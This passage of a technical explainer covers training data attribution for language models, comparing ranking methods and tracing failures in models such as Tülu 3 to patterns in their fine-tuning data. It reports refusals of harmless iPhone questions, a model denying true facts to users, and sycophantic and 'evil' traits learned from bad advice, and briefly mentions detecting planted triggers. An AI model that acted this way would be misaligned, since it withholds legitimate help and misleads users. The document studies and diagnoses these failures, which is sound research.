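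Real errors were harder to trace, but the method still helped. The researchers traced 20 summaries of New York Times articles that named people who were not in the article. Removing the 50,000 training examples that the method ranked highest and retraining cut the share of such summaries from 18.1% to 5.2%, though it made the summaries slightly less similar to the reference summaries. Removing the same number of examples using TracIn's ranking left the share at 17.9%. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the method needed only five failures to lower the error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%, though cleaning the data with hand-written rules lowered it to 1.4%.

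Those results come from small models and from data with many obvious mistakes. Ladhak and colleagues warn that the method may be less useful on well-curated data, and that removing examples may not help if the model has learned a misleading pattern from correct ones.

Later methods also rely on contrast but get it from other sources. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) pushes one copy of a model towards an output and another away from it, then compares their training losses, so it needs no corrected version of the output. Goodfire used refusals from the earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint as the good responses. It subtracted the model's internal activity on the refusal from its activity on the harmful response, then looked for preference pairs with a similar difference in activity between the accepted and rejected responses. Removing the top 30,000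 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%.

A contrast is not always necessary. Sindlinger and colleagues found it essential for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, but ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for the other two patterns and for facts.

### Letting a judge set the weights

Many failures have no obvious minimal correction. A harmful answer to a request for advice could be replaced by any number of good ones, and writing one by hand would make the attribution target depend on that answer's wording.

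Paulo and colleagues drew both sides of the contrast from the misaligned model, sampling ten answers to each question. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). They weighted each answer by how far its score was from the average for that question. If four answers score 1, 2, 8 and 9, the average is 5, and the weights are 4, 3, −3 and −4 when bad answers get positive weights, as in the table of targets. These weights add up to zero, so anything that all four answers share equally, such as being in English or giving advice, cancels out of the combined gradient.

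This target covers a broad behaviour without hand-written corrections, but it works only if the scores vary between answers. If the model answers 48 every time, every answer gets the same score, all the weights are zero and there is nothing to trace. The target also includes anything that correlates with the judge's scores. If the harmful answers tend to be shorter, the ranking will partly reflect length. Paulo and colleagues checked their judge against GPT-4.1-mini and found a correlation of about 0.9. This makes a quirk of one judge less likely but does not rule out a bias that both models share.

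### Concept Influence

Researchers can also define a broad behaviour using the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that tracks a trait, for example by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the trait from the activations. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues use the strength of such a direction, instead of the loss, as the target in the influence formula and leave the rest unchanged. In the triangle case, the direction could be the internal feature that promoted the number 48.

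The method still needs failing answers, because it measures the concept while the model processes them. The researchers collected answers from the fine-tuned model, had a judge rate them for the trait, and averaged the gradients of the five worst. Using only the worst answer made little difference.

The researchers tested Concept Influence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The four fine-tuning datasets covered biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was sound. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and had a judge score the trait. For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets. It also beat them for sycophancy, though on two of the datasets a shortcut that needs less compute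 did better still.

One answer shows how the two methods differ. Asked about revenge, the fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the influential training data by theme. Standard influence functions gave more weight to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence gave more weight to historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and attributed most of the influence to the harmful half of the data. This is only one example, but it is what one would expect if the plain loss was tracking the answer's incidental details.

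Concept Influence is no faster than the standard method. The paper derives two shortcuts by dropping the Hessian and then further terms. Projection Difference compares how strongly the concept appears in a training response and in the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector Filter measures the concept only in the training response. Both can run before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
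|---|---|---|
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4× |

The times for the two slow methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference in speed is larger. But the shortcuts are less robust. When the harmful data was far from the trait in subject, as with wrong maths solutions and "evil", Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. *Concept Influence* therefore recommends the gradient-based version when the training data is far from the behaviour, and the shortcuts when it is close.

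The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on OASST1, a real collection of assistant conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Vector Filter did best. Training on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on subsets above 10% of the data and slightly worse on very small ones, though the latter difference was within the margin of error. The clear advantage seen on the synthetic datasets was much smaller on real data, where there was also much less harm to remove.

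Attribution for a concept target depends on how accurately the chosen direction represents the concept. If a probe for "evil" also responds to angry language, the ranking will favour angry text. Even an accurate direction may not lead to a short list of causes. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept, so removing the highest-ranked examples may leave the concept in place.

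Measuring influence on a concept instead of a loss also changes the scores considerably. On three of the four synthetic datasets, scores from Concept Influence and standard influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and likewise found that different families of methods only partly agree on which data matters.

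### Signs of a badly chosen target

One warning sign is that the same examples rank high for unrelated queries. Influence scores grow with the size of an example's gradient, so an example with a very large gradient can rank high for almost any target. Dividing by the size of the gradient removes that advantage but can favor other examples instead. Sindlinger and colleagues blame this step for the many fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", among their highest-ranked sentences.

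Overlap in the returned examples is not a concern when the queries share the failure. Paulo and colleagues sorted their questions into everyday advice, safety, and the model's own outlook, and a target built from one group worked reasonably well for the others. To check whether overlap comes from the failure or from a shared topic or format, a developer can trace some good answers on the same topic and in the same format as the bad ones. If this returns the same examples, the target mostly measures topic or format.

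Another test is to reword the failure, which should change the list little if the meaning stays the same. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote each target in five ways and used LESS to select the top 5% of the training data for each version. The average Jaccard similarity between the selections was 48% for LLaMA-2-7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Two random selections of that size would score under 3%, so a good part of the list stayed the same. But on the HellaSwag benchmark, where only the wording of the instructions changed, the similarity was 23% and 18%. Gu and colleagues raised the averages to 58% and 49% by using gradients from a single layer that responds little to wording and combining the result with a measure of similarity in meaning, but rewording still replaced a sizeable part of the list.

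## Choosing a method to rank training examples

Once a developer has defined the target behaviour, a ranking method scores every training example by its influence on that behaviour and sorts the examples by score. Methods range from comparing only text, which takes the least compute, to retraining the model many times, which takes the most. Most methods in between compare gradients, and they differ mainly in how they correct the gradients and how many saved copies of the model they use.

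### Keyword and embedding search

BM25 scores a training example by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search returns the training examples whose lists are closest to the query's. Both methods need the training data but not the model under investigation, and both can reuse one index for every query.

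*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with gradient methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Each query was a fact, such as the country where Carleton College is located. The methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of only two or three stated the fact. BM25 found those sentences better than the gradient methods did. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for a single step on a retrieved example and checked whether the fact became more probable. Their gradient method, TrackStar, did best on this test. The results of the two tests became more similar as models grew larger and trained on more text.

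Text search is a sensible first step when a failure has distinctive content, such as a wrong name or the triangle problem with the faulty label. It will miss training examples that caused the failure but don't resemble it.

### Comparing gradients

The simplest method that uses the model is Grad-Dot, which takes the dot product of the gradient of the target behaviour and the gradient of the loss on each training example. This is the influence formula without the Hessian. Grad-Cos also divides by the lengths of the two gradients. Both methods need the final weights and a forward and backward pass for every training example, which takes about as much compute as one more epoch of training.

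Storing the gradients is a bigger problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient has 7 billion entries and takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Gradients for 50,000 examples take up 700 terabytes.

One remedy uses the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. Such a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. The gradient for that table is a sum over the example's tokens:

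∇L = Σ g a^T

Here a is the layer's input at a token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. A program can store the a's and g's instead of building the full table. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, this means storing 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. But comparing two examples in this form means comparing every token of one with every token of the other, which is slow for long texts. The software library described in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing resources each form would need for each layer and uses the form that needs less. It ran 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest competing library, and handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 graphics processors (GPUs). Each of those runs scored only 512 training sequences.

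The other remedy is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. Dot products between the short lists roughly match those between the original gradients. A developer can compute the lists once and reuse them for every later query. At 65,536 numbers per example, the lists for 50,000 examples take about 6.6 gigabytes.

### TrackStar

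Some entries of the raw gradients are large for almost every example and can dominate the comparison. To correct for this, TrackStar first divides each entry by its typical size, √V, where V is an average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep during training. It then projects the result to a vector of 65,536 numbers, shrinks the directions in which many examples have large gradients, and scales the vector to length 1. The score is the dot product of the query's vector and the training example's vector.

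The shrinking step can also reduce the effect of a format that the queries share. Chang and colleagues estimated the common directions mostly from the queries, giving them a weight of 90% or 99% and the training data the rest. The step then shrinks whatever the queries have in common, including template wording such as "is located in the following country".

TrackStar needs the weights, the data, the optimiser's V and a set of similar queries. A team that kept only the weights could estimate V by averaging squared gradients over a sample of the data. The compute required grows in proportion to the size of the model and the dataset. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search all 365 million examples of a pretraining corpus without filtering them first, so it suits very large datasets and many queries in the same format.

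### TRAK and what its approximations preserve

TRAK treats the trained model as if its output were a linear function of its parameters. It projects each example's gradient to k numbers, written φ, and applies a leave-one-out formula for linear models. In its simplified form, the score of a training example z is

score of z = ℓ′ · φ(test)^T (Φ^T Φ)⁻¹ φ(z)

Φ is the table of φ's for all the training examples, and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss on z, which is small if the model already fits z well. The matrix to invert is only k × k. TRAK works with one trained model, but averaging over several works better. Each extra model requires another training run and another pass to compute gradients.

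*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each step adds. Treating the model as linear can cause an error as large as the influence itself, while the leave-one-out formula adds almost none. The projection can seriously distort the ranking because it shrinks strong scores more than weak ones. If the model has d parameters, the score of a training example identical to the test point is multiplied by about k/d, but scores of unrelated examples are multiplied by about √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, the strong score falls to about a hundredth of its size and the weak ones to about a tenth, so an example that began with nine times the score of an unrelated one ends up slightly below it.

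A simulation with 200 parameters and three classes tested this. The table shows the ratio of the 5th-percentile score among the identical examples to the 95th-percentile score among the unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are fairly well separated.

| Score | Low identical score ÷ high unrelated score |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After treating the model as linear | 1.49 |
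| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 75% of d | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 50% of d | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 25% of d | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 10% of d | 0.42 |

So TRAK can get the sizes and exact order of the scores badly wrong and still separate strong influences from weak ones, provided k is large enough. That is mostly sufficient for a developer who needs only a shortlist. Within the top fifty examples, the scores are not reliable evidence of which example mattered more or of where deletion should stop, so it makes sense to treat those examples as an unordered set. It also helps to double k and check whether the same examples come back.

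This may not hold for language models. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, and a fine-tuned language model usually has far more parameters than examples. The simulation also used exact copies of the test point as its related examples, which is the easiest case. Even a ratio above 1 does not guarantee that unrelated examples stay out of the top ten, because 5% of them lie above the 95th percentile by definition, which is about 2,500 examples in a dataset of 50,000.

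TRAK ranks training sentences much less accurately when the pool of candidates is large. Chang and colleagues measured it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the drop mostly to how TRAK computes and corrects its gradients, and to its not scaling them to equal length. But a larger pool also makes ranking harder in itself, because it contains more unrelated sentences that could outscore the right one. If one in 100,000 does, a pool of 300 will almost never contain one, while a pool of 19.6 million will contain about 196.

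Near-copies can also fill a shortlist. If the data contains fifty versions of one bad example, a simple ranking may place all fifty above an example that points to a different cause. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) choose examples one at a time, and each one must further reduce the uncertainty about the output. This gives a more varied list to read. The method is less suitable for deciding what to delete, because deletion has to catch all fifty copies. The score also doesn't show whether an example promoted or opposed the behaviour.

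### Influence functions with EK-FAC

Influence functions keep the inverse Hessian, which is enormous. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it has 16.8 million rows and as many columns. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate it. They drop a second-derivative term that is hard to compute and ignore interactions between layers. Within a layer, they assume that the inputs a are uncorrelated with the output gradients g. Two much smaller tables can then stand in for the layer's Hessian: A, the average of a a^T, and G, the average of g g^T. If Q is the gradient of the target behaviour for that layer, the corrected gradient is

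G⁻¹ Q A⁻¹

and the influence score is its dot product with the training example's gradient, summed over layers. A and G have 16.8 million entries each, against about 280 trillion for the full table. EK-FAC keeps the main directions of curvature that K-FAC finds but estimates the amount of curvature along each one more accurately.

This method needs the final weights and the training data, but no checkpoints or optimiser state. It takes one pass over the data to estimate A and G and another to compute the training gradients. Full gradients are too large to store, so each new batch of queries usually needs another pass. Tools such as LogIX avoid these extra passes by projecting the gradients to a smaller size first, then applying the correction to the projected gradients.

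*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) measured how much the correction helps on a transformer small enough to retrain hundreds of times, using the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute the LDS, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, and check how well the totals predict the retrained models' outputs. The LDS is about 0 for random influence scores and 1 for perfect ones. With LogIX, the correction raised it modestly, from 0.59 to 0.63. EK-FAC with full gradients suits a developer who has a few important targets and enough compute to pass over the data for each.

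### Following or repeating the training run

All these methods can work from the finished model alone, but an example that the model learned early may have almost no gradient left by then. TracIn adds up gradient dot products from several checkpoints, which requires saved checkpoints and learning rates, and a pass over the data for each checkpoint. More elaborate methods also estimate how later training preserved or erased an example's effect. AdamW-influence, for instance, accounts for the optimiser's running averages.

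There is at best suggestive evidence that using gradients from throughout training ranks examples better than using only the final model's gradients. In one fine-tuning run of the small model GPT-2, Nautiyal found that gradients summed over training had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.087, compared with 0.031 for gradients from the final model, but the difference was within about one standard deviation.

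Repeated retraining is the most direct approach and takes the most compute. Leave-one-out retraining needs a separate run for every example. The datamodels method instead trains models on many random subsets of the data, then fits a simple model that predicts the behaviour from which examples each subset contained. Chang and colleagues count such simulation methods among the most accurate, but consider them unworkable for pretraining because even one run takes so much compute. Repeated retraining makes sense for small models and for checking methods that need less compute.

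| Method | Needs besides the training data | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 or embeddings | Nothing from the model | Building an index | As a first look, or when the failure has distinctive content |
| Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos | Final weights | One gradient pass | For a quick ranking that uses the model |
| TrackStar | Weights and optimiser averages | One gradient pass and a stored index | For very large datasets and many similar queries |
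| TRAK | Weights, and the means to retrain for the stronger version | One gradient pass per model | For a shortlist from a moderate pool |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | A curvature pass, then a gradient pass per batch of queries | For a few important targets |
| TracIn and its successors | Checkpoints, learning rates, sometimes optimiser state | A gradient pass per checkpoint | When the history of training matters |
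| Repeated retraining | The full training setup | Hundreds of training runs or more | For small models and for checking other methods |

### When only the final model is available

Someone who downloads an open model may have its weights and training data but no intermediate checkpoints and no way to repeat the training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the question then becomes how sensitive the model is now to a training example. The final weights can be used to test this, but they don't show what the example contributed during training.

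Their reference standard is further training. Starting from the final weights, continue training on all the data, then start again from the same weights and continue without example z:

sensitivity to z = average of [f(further training without z) − f(further training on everything)]

The subtraction matters because training rarely stops at an exact minimum, so the model would keep changing even with nothing removed. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random orderings of the data for each of 50 or 100 examples. This required at least 5,000 short runs per dataset, although most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 orderings.

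They compared eight gradient methods with this standard on tabular, image and text data. Grad-Dot matched it best when further training was brief, and got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable over longer training but never matched the standard as closely as Grad-Dot did at its best. DataInf, which approximates influence functions, gave nearly the same scores as Grad-Dot, and TRAK with a single model did poorly. Every method agreed with the standard much less on images and text than on tabular data.

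A more elaborate formula is not necessarily better in this setting. A reasonable approach is to draw up one shortlist with Grad-Dot and another with an influence function, then run further training leaving out the few examples that matter most, one at a time. With ten orderings and ten examples, this takes about 110 short runs, including those on the full data.

### An outsider without the weights

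People outside the company that makes a commercial model may only be able to send it questions. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a workaround in which they trained a substitute model on the same data and computed the influence scores on the substitute. They then measured how well the substitute's TRAK scores predicted how the real model behaved when retrained on subsets of the data.

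The substitute had to belong to the same family of architectures. For the image classifier ResNet-9, a substitute of the same design scored an LDS of 0.32, and a deeper version scored 0.28. ResNet-18, which is nearly the same size as the deeper version but has a different layout, scored only 0.10. For GPT-2, the smaller DistilGPT2 did about as well as GPT-2 itself (0.165 against 0.169), and a version with 3% of the parameters still scored 0.10. Training the substitute to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference, presumably because models with similar outputs can have quite different gradients.

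The outsider may not need to fine-tune the substitute. Scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. A team could use such scores to screen data before paying for training.

The outsider still needs the training data to have examples to rank, and developers of commercial models seldom release it in full. A good LDS score also does not show that the substitute can explain a particular bad answer from the deployed model, because LDS tests predictions about retrained models.

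### Logging gradients during training

Training already computes the gradients that attribution needs, then discards them. Nautiyal's tool Traceprop keeps a compressed record instead. As each batch passes through the model, Traceprop captures the inputs (a) and output gradients (g) of the chosen layers, projects both to short lists of numbers, and stores a small summary for each example. It also uses these lists to build the tables for the K-FAC correction, so later queries don't require another pass over the training data.

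Nautiyal timed this on LoRA fine-tuning of Pythia, a family of open language models, using an A100 GPU. It added 2.6% to the training time of the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setting of LogIX. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it added 11.3%, compared with 27.0%. The two models used different number formats, so these figures don't show how the added time grows with model size.

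There is much less evidence about the methods' quality than about their speed. On the small transformer, Traceprop and LogIX both had an LDS of about 0.64. On a fine-tuned Pythia with 160 million parameters, no method scored above 0.07, and Nautiyal could not tell the methods apart. This is probably because a pretrained model barely depends on any single fine-tuning example for a task it can already partly do.

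Gradient attribution also had no advantage in finding planted faults. For wrong labels, ranking examples by gradient size did as well as ranking them by their influence on their own loss, so a developer who suspects wrong labels should try gradient size first. For planted triggers that switch on a bad behaviour, comparing the model's internal representations worked better than gradient attribution.

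The log covers only the recorded examples and layers. A log from LoRA fine-tuning can be used to rank the fine-tuning examples for any later failure, but not the pretraining examples.

### Building provenance into the model

Another way to prepare is to change the model so that its outputs carry information about where they came from. This has to happen during training.

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset a tag and trains the model on every example twice, once normally and once with a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer who then adds the marker to a question gets the answer followed by a tag. The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B with five datasets, four for fine-tuning and one for reinforcement learning. On new questions from those datasets, the tag was right about 96% of the time. A separate classifier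 with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%.

That comparison matters because the classifier had no connection to the model it was evaluating. The test counts a tag as correct if it names the dataset the question came from, so a model can score well by recognising the type of question, without showing that the dataset caused the answer. A harder and more useful test would involve failures that don't resemble the training data that caused them, such as harmful answers about unrelated subjects after training on bad advice about cars.

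DebugLM did better than the alternatives when tags were finer, including one for each of 199 fictional authors, and when answers were single letters, which give an outside classifier almost no information. On questions that drew on two sources, it found both more than 99% of the time, but the test allowed ten attempts and did not penalise wrong tags. Developers can also put a dataset's tag before a question to make the model refuse if the question belongs to that dataset, and this worked almost perfectly. The method can't identify an individual example, such as the mislabelled triangle problem, and adding it to a finished model requires more training.

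Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, change the architecture instead. Their model, PRISM, has a bank of learned prototypes, each of which training keeps close to a cluster of real training contexts. To predict a token, the model picks the few prototypes most similar to its final internal state and adds up their contributions:

token scores = contributions of the active prototypes + a remainder

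A developer can see which prototypes favoured a token and look up the training text around each one. The remainder covers what the prototypes do not explain. The models ranged from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters and used up to 50 billion training tokens. Their average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models of the same size.

Because each training token uses only a few prototypes, PRISM can store a short record of it. On a model with 124 million parameters, PRISM's scoring was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC's with these records, but only about twice as fast without them. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but EK-FAC is itself an approximation, and Ley and colleagues left fuller retraining tests to future work.

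Prototypes also gave some direct control over the model's output. Suppressing 86 prototypes linked to sexual content, out of 16,384 in total, cut the average score for such content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, without lowering the quality of the text. But PRISM traces single tokens rather than whole answers or documents, and it covers only the last step of the computation. If earlier layers selected the wrong prototypes, PRISM does not show which training data caused the error.

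### A worked choice

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 50,000 examples. Training took 12 hours for three passes through the data, or about 4 hours per pass. The team has the final weights, the data and 40 similar failures, but it logged nothing during training.

BM25 and embedding search should come first, since they need no gradients from the model. If wrong labels are a likely cause of the failure, the training examples should also be ranked by the size of their gradients, which takes one pass over the training data.

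If these turn up nothing convincing, projected gradients with a K-FAC-style correction are probably the best use of compute. The gradient pass takes about 4 hours. In Nautiyal's test with 1 billion parameters, a full curvature pass took 1.38 times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass, so it would take about 5.5 hours here. After that, the team can trace all 40 failures, and any later ones, from the stored lists.

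Standard influence functions with full gradients would take more compute. At the speed that *Concept Influence* reports, they would take about 16 hours to process 50,000 examples, not counting the inverse Hessian. That may be worthwhile for investigating one serious failure. Leave-one-out retraining is impractical because 50,000 runs of 12 hours each would take 68 years on the same hardware.

Every method scored close to zero on the fine-tuned Pythia, so the team should not assume that the ranking works. It could add 50 examples with a known fault to the data, fine-tune once more, and compare how many of the 50 each method ranks near the top. The training run takes 12 hours, plus the passes for each method. If BM25 finds as many as the gradients do, the team can stop computing gradients.

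Logging with Traceprop would add about 80 minutes to the next training run, based on the 11.3% overhead measured at 6.9 billion parameters. If the team mainly wants to know which supplier's data a type of answer resembles, a small classifier trained on the supplier labels would be simpler than retraining the model with tags. Most of the remaining computing time should go to retraining without the suspected examples. Paulo and colleagues used twelve runs for each filtering experiment, which would take six days here.

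## Tracing a failure to a pattern in the data

The mislabelled triangle problem is a single faulty item, and a developer who finds it can correct the label. Other failures can arise even when every training example is sound, because together the examples link a behaviour to an incidental feature of the prompt, such as its format or vocabulary. A ranked list of examples is then hard to interpret, because each one looks fine.

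In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of training photos of sheep, left the photos of cows alone, and trained a classifier to tell the animals apart. The classifier learned to rely on the square, so it often misclassified sheep without one as cows. When they ranked the training photos by gradient similarity to one of these errors, the top results were correctly labelled sheep. The cause became visible only when they also computed which pixels drove the similarity score.

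In text, the shared feature can be much less obvious than a red square. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that such features cause many odd failures in language models. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. A chunk contains examples of the behaviour but rarely examples of where it doesn't apply, so the model may learn to associate the behaviour with other features the chunk's prompts share.

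When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was wrong, then gave 13 as the correct result. The model could evidently compute the sum, but something about the question made it contradict the user. Similarly, in the failure that Goodfire traced, OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests only when the prompt also included instructions on how to write the answer.

### Finding failures with SURF

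SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) searches for a kind of failure that the user describes in a rubric, such as contradicting true statements. It needs only to send prompts to the model and read the answers. It builds the prompts from attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they violate the rubric. SURF then favours the attributes that led to the worst answers. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds.

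To check that the failures were not flukes, Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most experiments, the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made Claude's failures much rarer, so developers should reproduce a failure with the context that users have.

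### Tracing failures with TURF

Tracing a failure requires access to the training data, so the researchers used Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches the model's roughly 940,000 supervised fine-tuning examples.

The preparation happens once. A language model writes ten attributes for every prompt and ten for every response. TURF then uses an embedding model to sort the prompt attributes into about 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" land in the same one. The response attributes stay separate. Given a failing prompt and response, TURF takes five steps:

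1. A judge that has not seen the rubric lists ten attributes of the response. A judge that knew the rubric would tend to restate the fault, for example as "didn't follow instructions".
2. Another judge reads the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the fault.
3. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 training response attributes closest to it in meaning.
4. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes appears.
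5. It matches each attribute of the failing prompt to its nearest cluster. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one example, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in at most ten words and without code. The model gave a long answer full of code. The count was 847 out of 1,000 for prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 for those that mentioned Python, and 3 for those in Korean. The mention of a programming concept had apparently outweighed the instruction not to write code.

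TURF shows which prompt features appear with a given kind of response in the data, without using gradients or weights. The researchers infer from this that the model learned the connection.

### Patterns in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. TURF's count for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. A coding problem can reasonably use "elucidate", but the word appeared mostly in such problems during training.

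A very small part of the training data can have a similar effect. About 220 prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had created it, and the model sometimes also credited Ai2 with creating other companies' models. The count was 212 out of 1,000, and it is low only because the data contains so few prompts about identity.

Another pattern in the data made Tülu 3 worse at mathematics by teaching it to use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, more often when a problem contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The model cannot run Python, so it sometimes invented the results. The pattern came from one maths dataset, which supplied 6.8% of the fine-tuning examples. LaTeX appeared in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and about 65% of its responses used SymPy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another dataset without changing their meaning,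 the model used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

They also restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering in one word without reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, hardly changed. This comparison makes it less likely that the new style simply made the questions harder.

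Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search, without TURF, was enough to find several training examples in which the assistant refused to give details of that phone. The model also answered some simple questions with fiction about 8% of the time. Its training data included bad examples, such as a short story given in answer to a parent who wanted to encourage a child to read.

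### Retraining to test the link

The strongest evidence concerns the habit of denying facts. One of Tülu 3's datasets, Coconot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when a person invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the responses correctly reject the claim. The trained model also rejected true claims in this format, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

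Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these rejections and of examples that accept a true claim. The models denied true inventions less often when they were trained on fewer rejections or more acceptances. In every case they still rejected more than 90% of false claims, as the rejections were meant to teach them to do.

Leaving out all of Coconot also lowered the background rate of false denials, so the 250 prompts were not the only cause. A developer who deleted only the examples with the telltale format would miss part of the problem.

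The researchers ran a similar test on a harmless quirk. Tülu 3 ended its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93% of the training responses to problems in that format. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. The model used the phrase less often as the researchers added more two-part examples without it.

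### From a hit count to a cause

| Fault in Tülu 3 | Feature of the prompt | Hit count | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested code | Formal vocabulary | 831 | None reported |
| Crediting Ai2 with other models | Question about a model's creator | 212 | None reported |
| Invented tool results | LaTeX | Not reported | Added LaTeX to prompts |
| Answers without reasoning | Style of a data-extraction task | Not reported | Restyled prompts and compared another model |
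| Denying true inventions | "When did X invent Y?" | Not reported | Retrained on changed data |
| "I hope it is correct" | Two-part maths problem | Not reported | Retrained on changed data |

Only the two cases with reported hit counts lack a further test. The retraining experiments show that patterns of this kind can cause failures, but not how often the pattern with TURF's highest count is the real cause. Changing the prompts is a useful intermediate test because it shows that the finished model responds to the feature, but it doesn't show which training data made it do so.

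A hit count is also an incomplete measure of correlation. It gives the share of similar responses whose prompts have the feature, but the model has to learn how to respond to prompts with the feature, so the share of those prompts that get similar responses matters too. Suppose 50,000 of the 940,000 training responses contain code, and 40,000 of those have formal prompts. If TURF retrieves a fair sample of 1,000 code responses, the count for formality is about 800. If only 10,000 other prompts are formal, 80% of formal prompts lead to code, which is a strong signal. But suppose 40,000 of the code responses have English prompts, along with 700,000 other responses. The count for English is also about 800, but only about 5% of English prompts lead to code.

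TURF has no step that corrects for this, and it always ranks some attribute of the failing prompt first. A developer should therefore also check how common the feature is in the rest of the data and how often it leads to the behaviour. The figures for "elucidate" and "I hope it is correct" are closer to that second check.

Murray and colleagues report examples rather than a success rate, so it is hard to know what share of failures TURF can explain. The way they found the failures may also have made them easier to trace. SURF built its test prompts from attributes of Tülu 3's own fine-tuning prompts, which probably made it more likely to find failures with a match in that data.

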